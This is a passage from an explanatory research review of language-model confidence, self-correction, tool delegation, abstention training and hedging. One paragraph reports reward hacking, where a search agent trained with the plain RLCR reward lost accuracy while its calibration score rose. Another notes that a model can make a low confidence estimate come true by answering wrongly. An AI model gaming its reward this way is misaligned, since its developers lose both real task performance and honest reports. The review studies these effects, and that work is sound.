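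The percentages hardly changed when the models made mistakes. The models' average confidence in their first wrong step was between 95% and 100%. The on-track percentage fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's first mistakes and at no more than 1.6% of the other three models' first mistakes. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the on-track percentage separated sound reasoning from reasoning that had gone wrong with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.50 is chance.

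Theron then replaced both percentages, writing either 95% or 10% after the step, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| Model | After a mistake, 95% written | After a mistake, 10% written | After a sound step, 95% written | After a sound step, 10% written | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 36% |
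| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 45% |

A written doubt helped all four models recover from mistakes, but it also made them abandon sound reasoning. Suppose a monitor writes 10% whenever it suspects a mistake, and a share π of its suspicions are correct. If G is the gain in accuracy after a real mistake and L is the loss after a sound step, the doubts help on average when

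π × G > (1 − π) × L, which is the same as π > L / (G + L).

The last column gives this threshold. For Llama, G is 10.2 points and L is 13.0, so at least 56% of the steps the monitor flags must be actual mistakes. Telling Llama to re-examine its work whenever the on-track percentage fell below 50% strengthened both effects. When the percentage shown was 10%, Llama then recovered from 32.5% of mistakes but reached the right answer from only 53.4% of sound steps.

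So these models can act on a doubt once it is written down, but they don't produce one at the right moment. Theron measured only the written percentages, though, and the activations can carry a signal even when the percentage never changes.

### Correcting a finished answer

Gemma 3 27B has such a signal, and it offers the best evidence so far that monitoring helps a model correct itself. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer trivia questions and judge whether each answer was right. They then showed it the question, its first answer and its yes-or-no verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer to be. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma's first answer was always its most probable one, so chance in sampling a second answer can't explain the improvement.

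Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. But the prompt included Gemma's earlier verdict on each answer, so Gemma may have just followed that verdict. The wrong answers it had accepted are a better test because they all had the same verdict. Among these, a linear probe at the line break after the answer predicted which ones Gemma would change with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for behavioral measures such as stated confidence.

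Gemma's revisions were right only about a third of the time, whether or not it had rejected the original answer. For the 856 wrong answers that were revised, Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict which revisions would be right.

| Predictor | AUROC for a successful correction |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.52 |
| Strength of the yes-or-no verdict | 0.53 |
| Behavioral measures combined | 0.48 |
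| Probe at the line break | 0.61 |

Only the probe did better than chance, and not by much. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B gave a similar result, with AUROCs of 0.68 for the probe and 0.58 for the behavioral measures. The probe did much better, at 0.81 to 0.86, when Gemma corrected wrong answers that GPT-4o had written. But Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly itself, so the probe may partly detect whether Gemma can answer the question at all.

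Two checks bear on that possibility. Kumaran and colleagues measured how often Gemma answered each question correctly in 20 fresh attempts, and added that rate to the other predictors of whether the second answer would be right. Adding the probe still improved the prediction, but only from an AUROC of 0.915 to 0.934. The signal for successful correction was also specific to the task. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a probe trained on that task reached 0.86, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.55.

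The interventions in this study tested whether Gemma detects its errors, not whether it corrects them. Restoring the line break recovered most of Gemma's ability to judge a damaged answer, which is causal evidence that the signal affects the verdict. The evidence linking the signal to successful revision is only correlational. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may use the same signal to decide when to backtrack, but they list this as an open question in their study of abstention.

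### Delegating after a sentence of doubt

In *Nudgeability*, nine open reasoning models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families answered questions that require combining facts, and could call a search or retrieval tool. The researchers stopped each model at the end of its reasoning, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer.", and let it continue. In one case, a Qwen3 model had worked out that Gandhi could not have watched the TV show *Bonanza*, because he died 11 years before it began. When the sentence expressing doubt was inserted, the model ran a web search to confirm its answer.

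Sensitivity is the difference that the choice of sentence makes:

sensitivity = P(tool | doubt) − P(tool | confidence)

The median sensitivity was 20.6 percentage points across 18 combinations of model and task, and every value was positive. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, sensitivity was between 53 and 70 points.

To measure targeting, the researchers looked at the decisions that changed when they inserted a sentence, compared with an uninterrupted run. A change is well targeted if the model now delegates a problem it got wrong without tools, or now answers one it got right. The median share of well-targeted changes was 42%, but the share expected by chance varies by model and task. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 problems and answers them all itself, and a sentence of doubt makes it delegate 20. If it picked those 20 at random, about six would be problems it can't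 solve, so 30% of the changes would be well targeted. The researchers calculated this baseline for each model and task, and the models beat it by a median of only 2 points.

| Model and task | Sensitivity | Well-targeted changes | Expected from random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, given passages | 14.0 points | 58.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, web search | 17.3 points | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, given passages | 66.5 points | 29.1% | 29.5% |
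| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, web search | 70.0 points | 47.7% | 48.9% |

A model that changes most of its decisions in response to the sentence has little room to target those changes well. If it followed the sentence every time, it would change every decision it could, so its changes would match the random baseline exactly. A model with good control would act on the stated doubt when it can't solve the problem and disregard it when it can. Qwen3-4B came closest to this on the passage task.

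The experimenters wrote the inserted sentence and used the same one on every problem, so it tests the effect of wording and carries no information about whether the model is right. Any good targeting has to come from something the model adds. The weak targeting shows that the models rarely check such a sentence against their own competence, but it doesn't show how they would respond to doubt that arose from their own uncertainty. Even a neutral sentence that states no confidence, "This is the answer I arrived at," lowered Qwen3-32B's use of web search by 31.4 points.

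The models showed some control when no sentence was inserted. In 17 of the 18 combinations, they delegated a larger share of the problems they had previously failed than of those they had solved, with a median gap of 5.6 points. When the researchers replaced the tool with a free expert that was always right, the gap widened to about 10 points, but the models still answered 19% to 96% of the problems themselves. They had previously failed 11% to 45% of those problems.

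*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) finds even less connection between how often models call tools and how much they need them. It reports that models don't call tools less often as their own knowledge increases. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question on questions it almost always answered correctly without tools, and often made none on questions it almost never got right. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that first asking a model whether it needed a tool changed whether it called one on up to nearly half of the samples, so the model's answer is a poor guide to how it behaves when it isn't asked.

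As with retries, an outside program can make better use of the information inside a model than the model itself does. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a controller that used a probe of the model's activations reached 90.4% accuracy with about 0.76 tool calls per task. A controller that asked the model whether it could do the task without tools reached 87.1% with about the same number of calls.

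### Paying for help

Deciding whether to ask for help requires more than confidence in one's own answer. It also depends on how good the help is and what it costs. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, 2,291 multiple-choice questions and the option to consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point whoever gave it. If the expert is right with probability a, and asking costs a fee c plus a waiting cost w, then asking pays on average when

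p < a − c − w

where p is the model's chance of being right alone. You and colleagues estimated p from the model's answer probabilities in a separate run that didn't mention an expert.

Confidence guided when the models asked for help, and all seven asked more often when they were less confident. When waiting carried no penalty, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth, and on 0% to 52% of those in their most confident tenth.

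The models hardly responded to the expert's stated accuracy. When asking carried no penalty, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 5.6. The models also took too little account of the penalty for waiting. At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, even a right answer from the expert scored −0.5, which is worse than a wrong answer given alone, yet the models still asked on 21% to 94% of questions. In the RiskEval test, by contrast, models answered almost everything, however large the penalty for errors.

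Part of the difficulty is working out which action has the higher expected score. When the task contained only numbers and no question to answer, the seven models chose the better action on 59% to 69% of trials if they saw the probabilities and penalties, and on 83% to 99.7% if they saw both expected scores. But adding this information to the prompt of a real question made three of the models worse at answering the question.

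You and colleagues avoided that side effect by applying the formula outside the model. In another task, eight models could request an answer from an expert model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers kept all the answers fixed and used the formula to choose between the model's and the expert's. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. They then replaced the model's confidence in each question with a single number, its average accuracy on earlier questions. The gain was just as large, so it came from weighing the expert's accuracy and the costs properly, not from knowing which questions the model would get wrong.

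## Whether training reports changes actions, and training actions changes reports

Applying an outside formula that weighs a model's confidence against the payoffs often produces better decisions than the model makes on its own. Training might close that gap. If a model's reports and actions depend on the same internal signal, training that makes the signal more accurate should improve both, even when only one earns the reward. To test this, researchers can train a model to state its confidence and see whether it acts differently, or train it when to answer and when to delegate and see whether it states its confidence better. Training both together may produce a more useful model, but it can't show that one depends on the other, because the model may have learned two separate routines.

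Even if training transfers between reports and actions, that would not prove that the model reads its own state. Both could depend on knowledge about which questions are hard, as in the lookup table.

### Training reports and measuring actions

In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to state their confidence after solving a maths problem. They sampled ten solutions to each GSM8K training problem and used the share that were right as the target confidence. The training loss covered only the stated confidence. They gave the models no examples of how to check their work and no reward for doing so.

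By GPT-4.1's count, Llama checked its work, with phrases such as "recalculate", in 20% of its GSM8K responses after training, compared with under 1.5% before. It checked most often when its stated confidence was low. Responses with 0% confidence were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's average. The table shows the averages for both models, including on two test sets not used in training.

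| Model and test | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.81 | 68.7% | 71.3% | 227 | 289 |
| Llama, harder maths | 0.50 | 0.63 | 41.2% | 56.6% | 417 | 559 |
| Llama, science | 0.54 | 0.73 | 65.4% | 69.5% | 211 | 293 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.50 | 0.68 | 67.9% | 69.6% | 250 | 292 |
| Qwen, harder maths | 0.60 | 0.60 | 55.0% | 56.4% | 445 | 478 |
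| Qwen, science | 0.54 | 0.62 | 52.1% | 56.8% | 106 | 115 |

Practice at writing a confidence number can't explain most of the extra reasoning. When Jang and colleagues trained Llama on random confidence labels, its GSM8K responses averaged 239 tokens, much closer to the untrained model's 227 than to the 289 it reached with correct labels. Most of the accuracy gain disappeared too. But correct labels also carry information about which problems are hard, so Llama could have learned to write more on hard-looking problems without reading its own state. For this control, Jang and colleagues also measured response length, not how often responses contained a check.

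It is less clear that doubt causes the checking. The models stated their confidence after the solution, so second thoughts in the solution could have lowered it. When Jang and colleagues asked the trained Llama for its confidence before it reasoned, its estimate was about as well calibrated as when it answered afterward. An early estimate could therefore guide the reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. In some low-confidence responses, the model also controlled its reasoning poorly and fell into long, repetitive loops.

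Training the models to state their confidence before reasoning made them less accurate than the untrained model. Accuracy fell furthest when nothing in the training kept the reasoning close to the original. Jang and colleagues suspect that the model gained calibration at the expense of its reasoning. A model that has already stated 10% confidence can make that estimate more accurate by getting the answer wrong.

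Confidence training can also make a model's stated confidence better calibrated while changing little else. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers that the model gave with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

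Guo and colleagues then compared the two versions of the model token by token. Training had changed the probabilities at the digit that states the confidence, but hardly at all in the reasoning. The geometry of the activations at that digit was also nearly the same in every layer. They conclude that confidence training sharpens a structure that the untrained model already has. This suggests that confidence reports can be added without disturbing a model, but it gives little reason to expect different actions, because a model whose reasoning has barely changed will mostly check its work as often as before.

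The difference between the two studies may come from their tasks. Redoing a calculation often exposes a mistake in it, whereas thinking longer about a misremembered fact seldom helps. Guo and colleagues tried a supervised form of confidence training for comparison, and it lowered accuracy on factual questions from 24.5% to 21.1%.

In their study, a program outside the trained model, rather than the model itself, reads the model's confidence score and decides whether to search for evidence. The model then answers again. On 2,500 questions from five datasets, this combination got 41.6% right and searched on 48.1% of questions. The untrained model with a similar prompt got 21.8% right, and a system that always searched got 28.4%.

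Better-timed searches can't account for all of that gain, so the trained system must also have answered better when it didn't search. On Natural Questions, one of the five datasets, it got 52.4% right while searching on a quarter of the questions, compared with 29.2% for a system that never searched. Searches alone could explain the difference only if about 93% of them turned a wrong answer into a right one, but searching on every question lowered accuracy on this dataset to 25.4%.

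Agents that choose their own searches would make a better test. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained three such agents, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on rewards for both correct answers and calibrated confidence. With the reward they recommend, the calibration error of Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.30, and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. But they evaluated the agents only on accuracy and measures of confidence, so we can't tell from the results whether the agents searched more when they were unsure.

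One comparison by Xuan and colleagues does suggest an unwanted change in behavior. With the plain RLCR reward, the same agent's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%, while its AUROC rose to 0.94. They call this reward hacking. Their own reward avoids it because it is at least 1 for every right answer and at most 0 for every wrong one, whereas the RLCR reward is the same for both at zero confidence.

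No study seems to have trained a model only to state its confidence and then measured whether it declines the right questions more often. Researchers could run a related test by repeating the inserted-sentence experiment from *Nudgeability* before and after confidence training. This could show whether a statement of doubt affects delegation more after training, and whether the model gets better at ignoring doubts about problems it can solve.

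### A marker for doubt during reasoning

A confidence score at the end of a response can't show which step went wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore trained another version of their model to write a special marker, meaning "uncertain", wherever it had doubts during its reasoning. The reward depended on both the answer and the marker:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
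| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If p is the chance of being right, writing the marker pays on average when

3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p), which is the same as p < 4/7, or about 57%.

The marker is therefore a yes-or-no confidence report with a threshold built into its reward. An extra penalty discouraged the model from writing the marker more than twice.

When the model writes the marker, a probe reads the activations around it, and the probe's output determines whether an outside program searches. As with the confidence score, the model doesn't search itself. On held-out questions, this system triggered a search on 88.2% of those the trained model got wrong, compared with 15.1% for the untrained model. Of the searches it triggered, 83.2% were on questions the model had got wrong, up from 53.5% for the untrained model.

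Average accuracy over six datasets also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but most of this gain may come from formatting. The untrained model ended only 58.9% of its responses with the required answer line, while the trained model did so in nearly all of its responses. If responses without that line counted as wrong, the untrained model was right in about 30% of the responses that included it.

Marker training and confidence training had different effects inside the model. Marker training changed the probabilities of the marker and the words around it, and the activations diverged increasingly from the original model's in the later layers. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a new internal state that the model had to form. But the late layers also help determine the next word, so learning to insert an unfamiliar string mid-sentence might change them whether or not the model became better at detecting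 its errors.

### Training actions and measuring reports

The clearest evidence of transfer is from actions to reports. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on labels indicating only whether to answer a question or delegate it. Although this training didn't cover stating confidence, the model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty better afterward. The researchers measured that uncertainty across the answer options when the model answered the same questions separately.

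The pretrained model already had some of this ability, since its stated confidence matched its uncertainty better than chance. Ordinary instruction training improved the match. The directions in the activations linked to confidence reports also aligned with those linked to certainty about the answer. Intervening on these directions changed the reports but mostly preserved the accuracy of the answers, so the interventions did not work simply by damaging the model.

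The result is about the model's uncertainty, not about what is true. Nobody has yet repeated it on questions that one model finds easy and another finds hard.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct appears to have a signal shared by stated confidence and delegation, even without such training. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* identifies directions in the model's activations that correspond to uncertainty among answer options. The same directions carried over to other datasets, to stated confidence and to delegation, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had weaker and less consistent effects, so the model probably has other ways of deciding whether to delegate.

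Ackerman found that, after controlling for surface cues, most models' choices in the Delegate Game followed the spread of their answer probabilities more closely than their stated confidence did. This may help explain why training a model's decisions can improve its stated confidence. Training on decisions may strengthen the use of a signal that decisions already depend on, while training on stated confidence may do more to correct the reported numbers.

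But training a model's actions does not always improve its reports. For comparison, Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with MASH, a method by Gul and colleagues that penalizes excessive searching. Across three models and three test sets, the AUROC of these agents' stated confidence stayed within 0.03 of that of ordinary search agents, with no overall gain. A penalty for searching gives less precise information than a label for each question, because an agent can respond by searching less on every question. Transfer also failed when Steyvers and colleagues trained models to choose between two questions and then asked them to state their confidence as a number.

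Training an agent to use a tool can make it report more confidence in its wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence in its wrong answers to Natural Questions was 88% without tools and 95% after reinforcement learning with web search. On competition maths, the figure fell from 97% to 87% with a code interpreter. They suggest the tools differ because code often returns an error message when something is wrong, while a search almost always returns something that looks relevant.

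Training a model to decide whether it can solve a problem can also change its ability to solve it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that choose, before answering, whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. Supervised training could improve these choices but make the models worse at solving the problems, so that a model should then delegate some questions it used to answer correctly. Reinforcement learning improved the choices without this loss, and some of the improvement transferred to other subjects.

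### Teaching a model to follow a confidence target

In RiskEval, models answered nearly everything however large the penalty for errors, but prompts can sometimes change that. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for their confidence, listed principles such as truthfulness, and announced 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under this scoring, answering scores more on average than "I don't know" only above 70% confidence. GPT-5 mini, one of the models in RiskEval, went from answering 97% of questions about obscure subjects to answering 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. Selecting the same number of questions by highest stated confidence gave a slightly lower share, 32%.

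Zong and colleagues also tested the prompt with parts removed. Announcing the payoff for abstaining had the largest effect on selective answering, while asking for a numerical confidence kept the models from declining indiscriminately. Stating a confidence may therefore help a model decide whether to answer, even without training. Any study that trains a model to abstain should compare it with an untrained model given the same instructions.

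In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed a more general instruction, in which the prompt states a confidence target and the model answers only if its chance of being right is above that target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), He, He and colleagues trained models to do this with a method called RLEC. They started from the scoring in Tan and colleagues' quizzes: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is now the target in the prompt.

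Wu et al. had already trained a model with this reward and random targets, but its error rate hardly changed with the target. They attributed this to noise from training on so many targets at once, and other researchers argued that a single model lacks the capacity to learn every level of caution. He et al. found a simpler cause in the training algorithm.

The algorithm, called GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

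A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

A response becomes more likely in future if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. When a group contains only two kinds of outcome, the division removes the target's effect on A. The table shows A for a wrong answer when half the responses are wrong and half abstain, with the division and in two versions without it.

| Target | Reward for a wrong answer | A with division | A without division | A without division, rewards times (1 − t) |
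|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.11 | −1 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −1 | −4.5 | −0.45 |

With the division, the model learns that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it learns this no more strongly with a target of 0.9 than with a target of 0.1. The target has an effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

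Without the division, the penalty also grows without limit as the target approaches 1, so a few high-target questions can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, which changes their size but not the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The exponent b rises steadily from 0 to 1, so that the signal is strong early in training and stable by the end. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b fixed at 1, it hardly distinguished them.

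He and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on maths and HotpotQA questions. On eight test sets, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. When the same model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, or with the method of Wu and colleagues, changing the target barely affected its behaviour.

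By these figures, the higher target removed about 16 wrong answers and 14 right ones per 100 questions. With a target of 90%, the model was right to withhold answers that had roughly an even chance of being correct, but the answers it still gave were only 81% accurate.

The model learned to decide for itself whether to answer, whereas RLCR needs an outside rule that accepts an answer when its stated confidence reaches the target. The next table compares the two over targets (t) from 0 to 0.9. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and an abstention scores 0. The shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy on answered questions fell below the target.

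| Model and training | Accuracy when it must answer | Average shortfall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary RL | 58.2% | 4.9 points | 0.167 |
| 4B, RLCR with outside rule | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 30B, ordinary RL | 64.0% | 4.5 points | 0.195 |
| 30B, RLCR with outside rule | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| 30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

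RLCR's shortfall of 9 points in the smaller model is probably misleading. If a model answers nothing at a target of 0.9 and its accuracy there counts as zero, that target alone would account for all 9 points of the average shortfall over ten targets. The score is a fairer comparison, and the outside rule scored better with the smaller model while RLEC scored better with the larger one. On the larger model, the two methods made similar numbers of errors at equal abstention rates, but RLEC had the advantage because it could abstain more when the target was high.

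RLEC's control over abstention was finest on competition maths. As He and colleagues raised the target in steps of 0.01, abstention rose steadily, even between 0.90 and 0.95, beyond the range used in training. Raising the target from a low level removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones. The RLCR model stated confidence only in multiples of 10%, so an outside rule could not adjust its abstention as finely.

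The method did much worse on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, the larger model got 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. Its average shortfall was 36.8 points, which implies an accuracy of about 9% on the questions it chose to answer. It had learned to abstain more, but had barely learned to pick out the questions it could answer correctly.

He and colleagues inferred a distribution of confidence from how often the RLEC models abstained at each target, without asking the models to state their confidence. Asking them would also test whether the training carries over to their reports. If the same signal guides both abstention and stated confidence, the confidence a model states on a question should be close to the target at which it stops answering it.

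### Training a model to check before it answers

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained the judgement and the action together. Their method, VeriFY, teaches a model to work through these steps before it responds:

1. It gives a first answer.
2. It asks itself a related question, such as a rephrased version or one about something the answer implies.
3. It answers that question, then answers the original question again.
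4. It judges whether its two answers to the original question agree, then gives the answer if they do and abstains if they don't.

Each model wrote the answers in its own training examples, and a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the related questions and the judgements. The training loss excluded the steps with wrong answers so that the model would not learn them as facts.

The table gives the percentages of TriviaQA questions that three of the models answered correctly and incorrectly. The models abstained on the rest. One comparison method trains a model to refuse questions it previously got wrong, and another samples several answers and abstains if they disagree.

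| Model | Untrained, right / wrong | Refusal training, right / wrong | Repeated sampling, right / wrong | VeriFY, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 64.3 / 6.9 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.7 / 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 52.9 / 7.9 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 70.2 / 9.5 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.8 / 9.7 |

VeriFY removed more than half of the wrong answers from Gemma and Qwen and kept most of the right ones. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score highest for Gemma, Qwen and Llama, but with a 3-point penalty, repeated sampling would score higher for Qwen and Llama. On unfamiliar datasets, Gemma-2-9B did about as well with VeriFY as with repeated sampling, without the extra samples.

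Comparing a model's two answers to the same question can only catch errors that change the second time. Altinisik and colleagues kept a training example only if the first answer was right and the two answers agreed, or the first answer was wrong and they disagreed. This excluded cases in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice, so those errors were never labelled as errors and the model was not trained to abstain on them.

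Gemma-2-9B abstained on about 15% of questions after training on its own examples, but on only 1.5% after training on examples from Qwen2.5-7B. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that each family of models represents uncertainty differently, so examples from one family don't match the internal signals of a model from another. This is weak evidence that the models learn more than which questions are hard, because otherwise Qwen's examples should have worked better.

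However, examples from the much weaker Gemma-2-2B worked almost as well as Gemma-2-9B's own, with an abstention rate of 17%. The two models differ greatly in what they know (Gemma-2-9B gets 77% of the questions right and Gemma-2-2B 58.5%), so precise knowledge of the model's own errors can't be essential. Similarities in how related models write and process text could matter more.

### Abstention without learning to abstain

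A model that abstains well after training may have become better at detecting its errors, or only better at answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two by comparing methods that answer the same share of questions, c. The error rate among those answers is

r = r₀ / c − G₁ − ((1 − c) / c) × G₂

where r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G₁ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G₂ is the share of the declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

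For example, suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a method leaves 30 of them unanswered, 84% of which the model would have gotten wrong. About 15 errors remain among 70 answers, an error rate of 21%. If training also raises G₁ to 5%, the error rate falls to 16%.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They tested it on three open models and three sets of factual questions. For comparison, they used the same models without TruthRL training and had an outside program withhold the answers with the lowest confidence.

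| Method | Share of declined questions that would have been wrong |
|---|---|
| Outside program using answer probability | 59.5% |
| Outside program using semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, so it is a measure of output consistency. The trained models were no better at choosing which questions to decline than an external program that measured their consistency. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average G₁ of 5.1%.

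Given this comparison, good abstention after training is not evidence of a new ability to detect errors, because the same information was available in the untrained models' answers. The comparison doesn't prove that the trained models rely on the consistency of their own answers, since two methods can be equally selective and still decline different questions.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and used a separate program, which probes the model's activations, to decide when to abstain. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this approach averaged an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its error rate was 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods that train a model to abstain. Developers can also adjust the program's caution by changing one threshold, whereas retraining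 with a different reward for abstaining barely changed TruthRL's abstention rate.

Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals. A probe refitted after that training still distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as before, so the activations still held much of the information about which answers were right.

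## Hedging that does not reflect uncertainty

People rarely ask a language model to give its confidence as a percentage. They judge how sure it is from wording such as "I think" or "it may be", so hedging that does not reflect the model's uncertainty can mislead them.

Essays written by models contain a lot of generic doubt. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It separated hedges that limit a claim or point to evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but limits no particular claim. A remark that an issue is complex would be an example. The models used performed hesitancy about twice as densely as the human authors, but the models were prompted to engage honestly with uncertainty and the human authors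 were not. The comparison also covers only wording, so it can't show how sure the models were.

### How much hedges reveal about errors

To find out whether hedges carry information, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions without mentioning confidence. The models included Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge. Hedges appeared on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. If a hedge is simply present or absent, its AUROC follows from those two rates:

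AUROC = ½ + ½ × (0.247 − 0.111) ≈ 0.57

Sadi and colleagues measured 0.56 with a slightly finer scale for wording. By their figures, a user who ignored every hedged answer would discard 17% of the answers and reduce the error rate among the rest only from 44% to 40%, so hedging in these models is weakly informative.

Each question also came in a version that left out its subject. One, for example, asked "Of which tribe was this chief?" without naming Geronimo. As with the missing paragraphs in HotpotQA, anyone who read the prompt could see that information was missing. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of these prompts and guessed on the rest. The guesses were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for answers to the full questions. But the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses, only slightly more than the 22.3% of wrong answers they hedged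 on the full questions, and only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing information or the assumption the model had made.

The 75.3% depends on what counts as a hedge. The raters grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements in a middle category, so some of the "unhedged" answers did express mild doubt. The raters also disagreed often about wording at first and had to score it again.

Asking models to hedge when unsure makes their hedges more informative. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*) trained a small program on human judgements to score how confident a sentence's wording is. The table shows the AUROC of that score with an ordinary prompt and with the instruction to hedge.

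| Model | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76, then 0.81 | 0.54, then 0.60 | 0.57, then 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47, then 0.56 | 0.63, then 0.68 | 0.68, then 0.72 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.51, then 0.70 | 0.53, then 0.62 | 0.57, then 0.71 |

Tao and colleagues counted refusals as zero confidence, so part of the AUROC comes from abstention. Even so, the models evidently had information about their errors that their default wording left out. Their numeric confidence often reflected more of it. For example, GPT-5 mini's percentages reached an AUROC of 0.79 on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects.

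In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if one model's "perhaps" means what "probably" means to a person. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the output consistency of the sentences in which a model used it. The averages for different phrases were close together, even though the consistency of individual sentences ranged from near 0 to near 1. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of this similarity came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can therefore learn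 much more from whether these models hedge than from which hedge they choose.

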